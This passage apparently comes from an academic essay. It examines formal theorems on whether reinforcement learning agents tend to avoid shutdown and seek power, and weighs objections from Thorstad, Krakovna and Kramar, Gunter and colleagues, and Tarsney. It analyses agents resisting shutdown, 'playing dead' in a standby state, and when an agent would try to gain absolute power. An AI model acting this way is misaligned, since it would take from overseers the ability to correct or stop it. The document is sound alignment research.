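|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 and 9.5 | 8.55 | Off |
| 9.5 | 0 and 10 | 9 | Off |
| 0 | 9.5 and 10 | 9.95 | Hub |

The slips make off better than the hub in two of the three cases, whereas the hub would be better in two of the three without them. This reversal can also happen across a whole orbit. If the five states have rewards of 0, 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999 in some order, shutdown is best for two thirds of the arrangements.

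The slips make much less difference on average. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, off is best for about 37% of reward functions instead of 33%. A little irregular randomness therefore removes the guarantee that covers every orbit but needn't weaken the tendency much. Turner and colleagues hope that future work will cover sets of destinations that are "almost similar", which would narrow this gap.

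It also matters whether the agent can correct a slip. If a robot that misses A rolls back to the hub, it can keep trying. It then ends up at A with probability 1, so the long-run results apply again.

Turner and colleagues expect many reinforcement learning environments to be regular enough for Theorem 6.13 to apply. If a robot can move reliably around three similar rooms, its long-run destinations fall into three matching groups, one per room, and swapping the room numbers turns one group into another. Simulated buildings fit this description better than real ones. For the conclusion about shutdown, however, the rooms don't have to match, as long as the robot can be sure of reaching a state other than shutdown and staying there.

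### Why the options must not overlap

Even an exact copy of an option can be best less often than the original if the copied option shares states with a rival. In the eight-state environment, staying at L1 forever is an exact copy of staying off forever. But with uniform rewards, staying off is best for about 24% of reward functions and staying at L1 for only 20%.

L1 does worse because the agent can also alternate between L1 and L2. When L2 has a high reward, alternating is better than staying at L1, but it may still be worse than being off. Swapping the rewards of off and L1 changes the value of alternating too, so the swap argument fails.

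The condition about shared states in Theorem 6.13 rules out this comparison. We can still use the theorem to compare off with both left-hand destinations together, and the result favors the left.

The theorem concerns where an agent ends up. We can draw conclusions about its first action only at a fork, where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run destinations and one set contains a copy of the other. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises average reward then does at least as well by choosing the action with the larger set. That action also leads to at least as much POWER for most distributions over reward functions. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common where some actions are irreversible.

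Suppose a left door leads to one end state and a right door to nine. If both doors lock behind the robot, going right is optimal for nine tenths of reward functions. But if a passage behind the left door also leads to the other nine states, going left is optimal for every reward function, because the robot can still reach all ten states and a few extra steps don't change its long-run average reward.

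Permanent shutdown creates a fork because the agent can't come back from it. But many real shutdowns are temporary. If an agent's operators always restart it in the same condition, it loses nothing in the long run by being switched off for a night.

Even a small chance that shutdown is permanent restores the incentive to avoid it. In the switch example, suppose there is a 1% chance that the operators never restart the agent. Shutting down on the way to an end state is then strictly worse for every reward function that ranks some end state above off. These make up k/(k + 1) of reward functions, the same share as if shutdown were always permanent. But the agent's expected loss from being switched off is a hundred times smaller, so it would give up much less to prevent it.

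### When seeking POWER is a detour

Turner and colleagues show that an action that leads to more POWER can be less likely to be optimal. In the environment mentioned earlier, going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3, while going northeast leads to a state with POWER 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3. The theorems are therefore not true by definition, even though having more options can never hurt an agent that chooses well.

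The following layout produces these numbers. North leads to a porch, where the agent can stay forever or walk on into a hall. Northeast leads to the hall, which has doors to two rooms that the agent cannot leave once it enters. An agent on the porch can therefore choose among three places to stay, and the average value of the best of three uniform rewards is 3/4. An agent in the hall can choose between two, for an average of 2/3.

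If the porch has the highest reward of the three, which happens a third of the time, the agent should go north. Otherwise one of the rooms is best. The agent could reach it by either route, but going by the porch would use an extra step that it could have spent in a better room, so it should go northeast.

This step matters because Turner and colleagues define optimal policies at γ = 1 as the limit of the optimal policies as γ approaches 1. If the agent maximized only its long-run average reward, the extra step would make no difference. North would then be optimal for every reward function, and northeast for only two thirds of them.

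POWER doesn't measure whether the agent could do just as well, slightly sooner, by going elsewhere. Here the agent can reach everything from the porch that it can reach from the hall, so the two routes don't lead to separate sets of destinations.

This isn't limited to uniform rewards. For most distributions over reward functions, in the theorems' sense of "most", north leads to at least as much POWER, but it isn't true that north is at least as likely to be optimal for most of them. So some feature of the environment has to connect having POWER with acting optimally, and at a fork that feature is the separate branches.

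### Thorstad's Dreamland

The shutdown examples so far mostly treat being off as a single state. Thorstad considers what would happen if designers replaced that state with a large network of states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step but can never leave the network. Each state corresponds to some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

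If Dreamland is large enough and the agent can stay in any of its states, Dreamland contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, with the same timing. Proposition 6.9 therefore applies, although it didn't when off was a single state. For most reward functions, entering Dreamland is now at least as good as going left or right, at any discount rate.

In the eight-state environment, three dream states are enough to make Dreamland the most common location of the agent's best destination. If the agent maximises average reward and rewards are drawn from a uniform distribution, its best destination is in Dreamland for about 49% of reward functions, on the right for 32% and on the left for 19%.

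As calculated earlier, in the switch example with m off states and k end states, an off state is best with probability m/(m + k). With nine end states, that probability is 50% if there are nine off states and 99% if there are 891. An agent in a Dreamland of 99 states has POWER 0.99, compared with 0.9 at the hub, although nothing it does there affects the outside world. POWER depends on how many differently rewarded futures the agent can choose among, even if none of them gives it influence over people.

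Thorstad uses Dreamland to argue that the threat isn't durable, because designers could easily remove it. If Turner and colleagues accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, he says, designers can solve the problem by teaching their agents about it. If they instead answer that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the dream states are and value them similarly, they give up the kind of counting their own argument relies on. We then couldn't conclude much from there being one shutdown state and many alternatives.

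Thorstad is quite sympathetic to the reply that the agent would recognize the trick. His other objections concern the step from avoiding shutdown to disempowering people, and what we can learn about a particular agent from permuted rewards.

### Does adding harmless states solve the problem?

A defender can accept that most reward functions favour Dreamland and still deny that building it would help. Adding states to an environment doesn't make an agent value them. Suppose designers give a robot vacuum cleaner a reward of 10 for being in a clean living room and 0 for everything else, then add 891 dream states. Each dream state gets a reward of 0 under their rule, so the robot still cleans the living room.

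The robot prefers Dreamland only if at least one dream state has a higher reward than any state outside it. But designers who could arrange that could instead give the same reward to the ordinary off state, which would make Dreamland unnecessary.

This seems a good reply to the proposed fix, but it also weakens the original argument. If 99% of the reward functions in an orbit can favour Dreamland while the one somebody wrote doesn't, then 90% can favour staying on while the one somebody wrote favours shutdown.

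### Which states can a reward function tell apart?

Turner gives another reply in *MDPs are not subjective*, arguing that the agent's inputs determine how many states there are. He adds that if Pac-Man's death really consisted of an enormous number of states, we could in theory write reward functions that treat them differently, and optimal policies would tend to have Pac-Man die immediately.

For Dreamland, the answer therefore depends on what the agent can observe. If its inputs are the same whichever sheep it is counting, Dreamland is a single off state. If it can see the number of sheep, a reward function could give 7 sheep a high value and 8 sheep a low one, so the dream states count separately. Turner's rule then implies that most reward functions favour Dreamland.

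That conclusion is mathematically correct, but people are unlikely to write a goal that depends on whether the agent has counted 7 sheep or 8. A defender could therefore merge states whenever plausible reward functions would treat them alike. Turner later acknowledged that most permutations of a practical goal are implausible. These permutations give one state a high reward and another a low reward with no simple rule behind the difference.

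A lack of variety in rewards matters even when the states aren't identical. Suppose every reward in Dreamland lies between some base value and 0.1 above it, and the base value is uniform between 0 and 0.9. The nine end states have independent uniform rewards between 0 and 1. The best state is then in Dreamland for at most about 11% of reward functions, even if Dreamland has a million states. If Dreamland were a single state with its own independent uniform reward between 0 and 1, the figure would be 10%.

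So a defender can keep counting outcomes, contrary to what Thorstad's dilemma suggests, by treating them as distinct only when their differences matter under plausible goals. The defender must then apply the same rule outside Dreamland. Suppose the nine end states are three parking spots in each of three rooms, and only the room matters under plausible goals. That leaves three outcomes besides shutdown, so shutdown is optimal for 1/4 of reward functions instead of 1/10.

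Under this rule, agents still tend to avoid shutdown as long as plausible goals distinguish at least two outcomes outside the off state. This modest requirement probably holds for most agents that do useful work, because people usually want machines to produce particular changes in the world. But it depends on which goals people choose, so the environment alone can't establish it. The argument rests less on symmetry the more its defender uses plausible goals to set the number of states.

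### Rewards for whole histories

Dreamland adds states to the off side. Changing what the reward depends on can have the same effect, even if the machine and its surroundings stay the same.

Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons at each of ten steps. At the first step, one of the buttons shuts it down. Its screen then stays blank, and its later presses do nothing. If it stays on, the screen shows its most recent presses, up to the last three. The share of reward functions that favour shutdown depends on whether the rewards apply to the final screen, to everything the agent sees, or to everything it sees and does. In each case, suppose the possibilities have independent rewards from the same continuous distribution:

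| What the reward depends on | Possibilities after shutting down | Possibilities after staying on | Share of reward functions favouring shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final screen | 1 | 8 | 11% |
| The whole sequence of screens | 1 | 512 | 0.2% |
| The sequence of screens and button presses | 512 | 512 | 50% |

When the agent is off, it sees only a blank screen, but it can still press the buttons in 512 different sequences, even though they have no effect. If the reward depends on those presses, the agent has exactly as many possibilities when off as when on, and the general tendency to avoid shutdown disappears.

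Turner has reached similar conclusions for environments without randomness. He calls the tendency to seek power moderate when rewards depend on states, strong when they depend on sequences of observations, and nonexistent when they depend on sequences of both actions and observations. With randomly assigned rewards of the last kind, optimal behaviour would look like random twitching.

We can produce the same result without changing the definition of reward if each state records everything the agent has done. *MDPs are not subjective* quotes a critic's example of a student who describes every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the text of the blog, different sequences of actions never lead to the same state. The environment becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every point, and all its states have the same POWER if their rewards are independent draws from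 one distribution.

Only a log that keeps recording the agent's choices after they have stopped having any other effect puts being on and being off on an equal footing. An ordinary video recording does not. In a discussion of the theorems, a critic asked about a robot in a room with a security camera, where the recorded video is part of the state. Turner replied that the camera differs from a true log of actions because, once the robot is off, its choices no longer affect what the camera sees, so the recordings would all be the same. The camera is therefore like the second row of the table, where the pull towards staying on is strongest.

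The critic also argued that in a deterministic world with reversible laws, a complete description of the present generally contains enough information to work out the past, including the agent's actions. Every state would then contain a log of those actions, even if nobody had installed one. Turner accepts that this removes the tendency if the agent sees the complete state, but not if it sees only part of it. Real agents see only part of the world, so the objection has limited force in practice, but it is a real difficulty for the MDP theorems, which assume that the agent sees everything.

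Turner still expects agents with realistic goals to avoid shutdown, because people don't choose goals by assigning arbitrary values to histories. In the button example, a reward function could have access to the whole log but depend only on the final screen. If all the reward functions considered were like this, the share that favour shutdown would fall from 50% back to 11%.

His expectation is reasonable, but the theorems don't prove it. The critic suggested that simple reward functions would mostly ignore a log of actions. Turner wasn't convinced, because a function that gives reward only if the log begins with a particular sequence is also simple to write. How often realistic goals favour staying on therefore depends on which goals people choose, as it did with Dreamland.

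### Does a history-based reward make an agent safe?

The power-seeking theorems do not cover the history-based rewards that Everitt and colleagues propose as a defence against input tampering. If we count reward functions over histories instead of states, half of those in the button example favour shutdown. One might therefore hope that this design prevents both reward tampering and shutdown avoidance.

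That hope depends on treating the function that designers write as a typical member of an orbit. Suppose the designers call the buttons 0 and 1, and they want the screen to end on 1-1-1. They give a reward of 1 to every history that achieves this and 0 to the others. All 64 histories that achieve it require the agent to stay on, so an optimal agent never shuts down.

If we scatter these 64 rewards at random over all 1,024 histories, some almost always land on histories where the agent stays on and some on histories where it is shut down. The agent can then get the full reward either way. Fewer than one arrangement in ten billion billion makes staying on strictly better. Almost every reward function in the orbit therefore makes staying on and shutting down equally good, but the designers' function makes staying on better, because they wanted the agent to do something it can do only while it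 is on.

The result also depends on what the history includes. If it includes observations but not actions, just 0.2% of reward functions favour shutdown (second row of the table). By that measure, changing from a state-based reward to one based on a history of observations makes things worse.

One kind of history-based reward limits what an agent can do to avoid shutdown by requiring an exact sequence of actions. An example is the grid-world reward function that requires the agent to step up, step right and then stop. If a person with an off switch is standing on that route, the agent can't walk around her without losing the reward, because a detour is a different sequence. The agent would still do better if nobody switched it off before it finished, but it can't earn anything by departing from the sequence to prevent that.

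This protection comes from leaving the agent no choice about how to do the task, so the agent benefits little from its ability to plan. To make the agent more useful, designers would have to reward many histories that complete the task, including ones in which it adapts to obstacles. A route around the person with the switch would then receive the same reward as any other route that moves the diamond.

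## What do the results say about a trained agent with one particular reward?

The original theorems are about optimal agents, and their results are counts over many reward functions. A trained agent is rarely optimal, and it has only one reward function, if it has one at all. Researchers have made more progress on extending the results to non-optimal agents than on extending them to a single reward function. As before, the figures for small examples are calculations from the published definitions unless the text names a source.

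### Agents that don't optimise

Turner and Tadepalli replace the optimal agent with any procedure that takes a parameter and picks an outcome. The parameter might be a reward function, and the procedure might be careful planning, a training run or a rule of thumb. They divide the outcomes into two sets, A and B, and ask how likely the procedure is to pick from each.

A procedure is retargetable from A to B if rearranging its parameter can turn a preference for A into a preference for B. The main theorem requires n rearrangements that meet three conditions:

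- Whenever the procedure favours A, each of the n rearrangements makes it favour B instead.
- Each rearranged parameter still belongs to the set of parameters under consideration.
- The rearrangements never produce the same parameter twice, even from different starting points.

If these conditions hold, then in every orbit at least n times as many parameters favour B as favour A. The proof uses the same kind of matching as the three-quarters bound for the eight-state environment, and it does not require the procedure to find the best outcome.

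A satisficer, for example, picks at random among the outcomes that are good enough. In the earlier Pac-Man example, where death and the two fruits are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, suppose that anything worth at least 3 is good enough. Each row below stands for two of the six possible orders:

| Value of death | Values of the two fruits | Chance that the satisficer dies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 and 0 | 1/2 |
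| 5 | 10 and 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 10 and 5 | 0 |

Two orders favour survival, none favours death, and four are ties. The theorem holds, but only because ties don't count against it. A caption in the paper gives the share that strictly favours survival as two thirds, which is correct for an optimal agent but not for this satisficer.

Averaged over all six orders, the satisficer is shut down one time in three, as often as an optimal agent. Suppose a procedure always ends in one of k + 1 permanent states and uses no information about them except their values. Across an orbit, each state has each value equally often, so the procedure picks each state with an average probability of 1/(k + 1). In the switch example, the average probability of shutdown is therefore 1/3 for an optimal agent, for one that always picks the worst outcome and for one that picks at random.

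Turner and Tadepalli prove the general tendency for a similar range of procedures. These procedures include choosing better outcomes with higher probability, and drawing a few options at random and taking the best.

This breadth also makes the theorem less alarming. With nine end states besides shutdown, an agent that picks at random stays on nine times out of ten, but it would give up nothing to avoid being switched off. The theorem covers where such agents end up but not how hard they would resist shutdown.

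The tendency can also disappear if the procedure treats shutdown specially. If the satisficer chooses death whenever death is good enough, and considers the fruits only when it isn't, it dies in four of the six cases. Swapping the values of death and the cherry may not change its choice, because death may still be worth 5, so the procedure isn't retargetable in the required sense. In the switch example, with uniform rewards between 0 and 1 and a threshold of 0.5, such a satisficer shuts down for half of all reward functions, however many end states there are.

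### Who can change the reward?

An agent that can't influence its reward function still got that function from someone. Turner and Tadepalli describe retargetability as a property of the training process, and power-seeking as a property of the trained agent. Preventing tampering restricts only the agent. If a factory burns a reward function into a robot vacuum's read-only memory, the robot can never change it, but the factory could have burned in a different one, so the production process is as retargetable as it would be with ordinary memory.

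This conclusion follows from the definitions, although the paper doesn't discuss tampering. Making the reward function permanent therefore doesn't by itself stop the theorem from applying.

Retargetability depends much more on what the agent can do. Turner and Tadepalli use the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player starts in a room with a key and has to get past traps to leave. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, explores too poorly to get out. It would stay in the first room however its designers valued the game's items, so they can't retarget it to other rooms.

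Suppose a better training method produces an agent that can reach three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. If the agent stays in the first room, the key must be worth more to it than the sword, and swapping the two values would make it leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable. In 2022, they thought existing agents were harmless in this respect because the agents couldn't learn the complicated sequences of actions needed to resist their designers.

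It also matters whether the parameter assigns values to outcomes or to actions. Suppose an agent playing a game has five possible first moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If the values are assigned to outcomes, the agent climbs down under most arrangements of those values, because most outcomes lie beyond the ladder. If they are assigned to moves and the agent takes the highest-valued one, it climbs down under only a fifth of the arrangements, so it usually dies.

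Counting over the ways an agent could value actions therefore gives no general tendency to survive. This is relevant to agents like those trained with MONA, which maximise an overseer's approval of their next action. Turner and Tadepalli consider agents less worrying, but also less useful, if designers can retarget them only over actions.

### The goal that training produces

The original theorems used optimal policies as a stand-in for highly intelligent agents, which suggests that a capable agent will maximise whatever reward it was trained on. Turner gave up this view in 2022, arguing in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that a capable agent needn't do so. Turner and Tadepalli explain in a footnote that reward changes the network during training but "doesn't ensure the agent generalizes to 'robustly optimizing reward'" in new situations. They also accept in their abstract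 that trained agents needn't be "even approximately reward-optimal".

Turner didn't give up the broader worry about power-seeking. He and Tadepalli speculate that different reward functions would train different internal goals into an agent, so designers could still retarget the agent by changing the reward function.

On this view, a protected reward function is less reassuring. Protection ensures that training uses the rewards the designers chose, but the agent may learn a different goal that produces the same behaviour.

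Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask what such an agent would do about shutdown. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in the training states is optimal. This set can include goals that call for different behaviour outside training. In the platform game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour fits both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

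Krakovna and Kramar then place the trained agent in a state it has never seen, where one action shuts it down. They swap the rewards of the shutdown state and a new state that the agent could keep revisiting. If the agent's goal favoured shutdown before the swap, it favours staying on afterwards. Both states are new, so the swap doesn't change what was optimal in training, and the resulting goal is also compatible with training. If n such states can each be swapped with the shutdown state, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in each orbit favour avoiding shutdown, counting ties.

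The result depends on several assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal that works like a reward function.
- Training picks this goal at random from the compatible set.
- The environment is finite, and no reward is negative.
- The discount rate γ is high enough for the agent's discounted visits to at least one of these states to add up to more than one.
- The agent can't get from the new state to any state it saw in training, and it never saw the shutdown state there.

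The assumption about negative rewards does more work than it might seem. In Turner and colleagues' model, an agent that is off collects the off state's reward at every later step. In Krakovna and Kramar's, it collects that reward only once. The difference is enormous in the switch example with nine end states, γ = 0.9 and uniform rewards:

| When the off state pays | Range of rewards | Share of reward functions for which off is optimal |
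|---|---|---|
| At every step | 0 to 1 | 14% |
| At every step | −1 to 0 | 14% |
| Once | 0 to 1 | About 1 in 43 billion |
| Once | −1 to 0 | 87% |

If shutdown gives a reward only once, running for longer raises an agent's total reward when its rewards are positive and lowers it when they are negative. Almost all the shutdown avoidance in the third row therefore comes from the sign of the rewards rather than the number of options.

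The one-time reward also explains why Krakovna and Kramar can give a guarantee at a fixed discount rate. In the switch example, their guarantee holds for any γ above 0.5. If the agent instead receives a reward at every step, no γ below 1 is high enough for the guarantee to hold for every orbit.

The last assumption on the list suggests including shutdowns in training as a precaution. Swapping the off state's reward may then change which behaviour was optimal in training, in which case the theorem no longer applies. The agent could still avoid shutdown in new surroundings if it gave some unfamiliar state a higher reward.

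The random choice of goal is the hardest assumption to accept. A compatible goal can assign any non-negative rewards to unseen states, so a robot trained to clean kitchens could have a goal that places enormous value on one unfamiliar cellar and none on the identical cellar next door. Learning methods usually treat similar states alike, so they are unlikely to choose evenly among compatible goals. Clark makes the related point that the theorem replaces one idealisation, optimality, with another. Krakovna and Kramar call for further work on how likely their assumptions are to hold.

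### Small changes around a safe agent

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the new surroundings have nothing in common with training. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) start with an agent that shuts down, then make only slight changes to its surroundings.

One of their results applies to near-optimal agents whose reward function is known. Suppose every policy within some margin of optimal reaches a shutdown state within N steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within half that margin reaches one within N + 1 steps on average. Two environments are similar if each state in one has a counterpart in the other with nearly the same reward and nearly the same chances of leading to similar states.

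If a designer has found one reward function that makes shutdown optimal by a clear margin, small changes to the environment won't make shutdown suboptimal, even if most permutations of the function favour staying on.

However, the guarantee requires that no other state closely resembles shutdown. A standby mode, for example, might be just like being off, except that the machine has a tiny chance of waking up at each step. Replacing the off state with standby is a very small change by Gunter and colleagues' measure, but the agent then never shuts down for good. They call this "playing dead", after the behaviour of digital organisms in evolution experiments.

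In the example, every route that used to lead to the off state now leads to standby, so the agent never chooses standby over a real shutdown. The example is good evidence that a small flaw in an off switch can make it useless, but weaker evidence that agents would pretend to shut down.

Gunter and colleagues prove another result, for agents whose behaviour is fixed, such as a trained language model. It limits how much the agent's probability of shutting down can fall when its inputs and surroundings change. If there is one shutdown state and the agent takes about T steps to reach it, the limit is roughly T(T + 1) times the size of the change. That is 110 times the change for T = 10 and 10,100 times for T = 100. With T = 100, a change of only 0.0001 gives a limit of about 1.01, so the result does not rule out the probability of shutdown falling from 1 to 0.

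Gunter and colleagues accept that the changes their theorems permit may be too small to be useful in practice. They add that a more capable model will be better at telling testing from deployment, which makes the two less similar by their measure. Their definition of safety also counts an agent as safe if it resists shutdown for a while but eventually shuts down.

### What do permutations tell us about one agent?

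Neither result about trained agents solves the problem that an agent acts on its actual values. Thorstad argues that facts about permutations of those values are "motivationally inert", meaning that we can infer little from them about what the agent will do.

In his example, the agent in the eight-state environment values the off state at 3, L1 and L2 at 2, R1 and R2 at 1, and the start and the two gates at 0, so it shuts down. If the off state swaps values with R1 or R2, the agent goes right, and if it swaps values with L1 or L2, the agent goes left.

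These values have 1,680 different arrangements. If the agent maximises average reward, shutdown is strictly best in 321 of them, another option is strictly best in 1,210, and 149 are ties. An agent with a randomly chosen arrangement would probably stay on, but the agent in the example shuts down every time.

Thorstad considers whether the theorems at least show that this agent is lucky to have such values. The agent would be lucky if a slightly different design or training environment could easily have produced one of the other arrangements, most of which favour staying on. He doubts that this is true of intelligent agents that learn their values in reasonably good training environments.

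He compares the agent to a person who could help an old lady across the street, which the person values at 1, or rob her, which the person values at −100. The person could also blackmail her, valued at −150, or murder her, valued at −500. Of the 24 ways to assign these four values to the four actions, 18 give a crime the highest value. This doesn't mean that the person had a three-in-four chance of becoming a criminal.

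The comparison is convincing for outcomes an agent has learned about, but less so for outcomes unlike anything in its training, which is the case Krakovna and Kramar analyse. Turner and colleagues can still reply that a harmless reward function may be hard to specify. But Turner later took the view that most permutations of a practical goal are implausible, and so concedes much of Thorstad's point about counting.

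Thorstad also thinks modern systems understand their instructions too well to make the worst mistakes. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a model can recognise a bad plan when someone describes it, but it is weaker evidence of what an agent would do during a long task of its own.

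A simple calculation shows what each side contributes. Suppose designers want the agent in the switch example to shut down. They succeed except with probability e, in which case the agent gets a random member of the orbit, with no ties. The agent then avoids shutdown with probability

e × k/(k + 1)

With nine end states, this is 0.9% if e is 1%, and 45% if e is 50%. The theorems give the factor k/(k + 1), which is close to 1 in a large environment. Thorstad and his opponents disagree mostly about the size of e, which the theorems don't give.

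Real mistakes aren't random either, and some could be worse than this calculation suggests. Designers who write a reward function for a task may forget about shutdown and leave the reward for the off state at 0. If the task gives any positive reward, the agent prefers to stay on.

### From avoiding shutdown to taking control

An agent that avoids shutdown needn't try to take control of anything else. The argument for catastrophe requires that many agents are likely to pursue some goal so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad accuses Turner and colleagues of "premise shifting" because their theorems support a much weaker claim. Shutdown avoidance would make an agent that was already pursuing such a goal harder to stop, but it wouldn't give the agent a reason to start.

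One argument connecting the two is that an agent that wants to keep its options open will take as many resources as possible. Thorstad answers that an agent can value options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. Money is useful for nearly everything he wants, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He also cites an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering people could even reduce an agent's options, since the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

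One could also say that the agent will seek POWER, which measures how well an agent could achieve various goals. But Thorstad points out that those goals might be to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea.

These are good objections to using the theorems as an argument for catastrophe, but they don't affect the narrower conclusion about shutdown. That conclusion is important in its own right. As Gunter and colleagues argue, an agent that sought power but didn't resist shutdown would probably do limited damage, because people would switch it off once they noticed.

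Gallow also questions how much we can infer from random goals. According to Clark, Gallow argues that randomly selected desires bias an agent towards certain choices but don't guarantee them. Gallow finds a bias towards preserving one's desires and another towards choices that leave more choices later, but none towards survival. He argues that the strength of these biases depends on how we specify the random desires.

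The result in the switch example depends in the same way on how many outcomes staying on is counted as. Gallow's conclusion also conflicts with the theorems less than it may appear to, because a result about a majority of each orbit shows a bias, not a guarantee.

Clark's argument that shutdown threatens any unfinished task doesn't rely on random desires. It seems right for most useful tasks, but Clark concedes that an argument giving the direction of an effect without its size "yields an incentive, not a prediction".

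### Options that no measure of power can rank

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a modest version of the claim that power is useful for most goals. He assumes the agent is certain its values won't change, so his results suit an agent with a fixed reward. In his model, a choice gives an agent more power if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probabilities over final outcomes.

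Tarsney proves that when one choice lets an agent do everything another would and more, an agent with random values is more likely to take that choice than the other. If the choice extends what the agent can do in every direction, the agent is almost certain to take it. Survival is usually the more powerful choice, because an agent that survives could normally get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing.

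Gallow has objected to a similar definition of power, arguing that it makes power useful by definition and the claim therefore uninteresting. Tarsney replies that his results also show that agents may make sacrifices or take risks to gain power, which isn't true by definition.

But many choices involve trade-offs. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof works for any number of outcomes from three upwards, and four make the arithmetic easy. The agent can either rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each:

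| Agent's choice | Expected value if one outcome is worth 0 and the rest 1 | Expected value if one outcome is worth 1 and the rest 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 1 | 1/3 |
| Make one outcome more likely | 5/6 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers protection against the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please prefers a better chance of the one good outcome. In general, making one outcome more likely is better when the best and worst outcomes are together worth more than the middle two. If all four values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, this happens exactly half the time. A measure based on uniform rewards would therefore rate the options as equal, even though each kind of agent in the table clearly prefers one.

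Near-absolute power is an exception. Whatever its values, an agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would do at least as well as it could in any other position. Tarsney argues that being very close to that position would be nearly as attractive. His results are therefore more informative about agents with a real chance of dominating everyone else than about agents in a world where many others can keep them in check.

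Whether an agent tries to gain absolute power depends partly on its particular values. Suppose it rates its best outcome at 1, its worst at 0 and its ordinary prospects at u. If an attempt leads to the best outcome with probability q and otherwise to the worst, the agent should try only if q is greater than u. An agent that rates its ordinary prospects at 0.3 needs better than a 30% chance of success, while one that rates them at 0.99 needs better than a 99% chance.

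Designers could therefore make a fixed reward function safer by rewarding ordinary success almost as much as anything else the agent could achieve. The protection would weaken as the agent became more capable, because q would rise.

### A reward chosen with care

If designers know an optimal agent's reward function and environment, they can work out directly whether shutting down is its best option, without counting permutations.

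Making shutdown optimal is easy if the agent doesn't have to be useful. Gunter and colleagues cite earlier work on agents that receive negative rewards while they run and a reward of 0 when they are off. Such an agent shuts itself down as soon as it can.

A useful agent should work until someone asks it to stop, which is much harder to achieve with a fixed reward. Suppose an agent maximises average reward, and it gets 6 per step while it works and x per step once it shuts down after a request. It gets more reward by ignoring or preventing requests if x is less than 6, and by provoking one if x is more than 6. If x is exactly 6, it has no reason to ignore, prevent or provoke requests, but it also has no reason to obey them.

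With discounting, a small range of values for x makes the agent obey requests without trying to cause them. If the agent loses one step's reward by provoking a request and γ is 0.9, that range is between 6 and about 6.67. At γ = 0.99, the upper limit falls to about 6.06, so designers have to set the reward more precisely for a more farsighted agent.

They would also need to foresee every other way the agent could affect whether a request arrives. Gunter and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, to their knowledge, building agents that cooperate with human intervention was still an open problem.

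Choosing the right reward function isn't enough, because a trained agent may learn another goal that fits the same training. None of these theorems gives the probability that an agent trained with a carefully chosen reward will resist shutdown. Estimating that probability would require evidence about which goals training produces, especially for situations the agent hasn't yet met.
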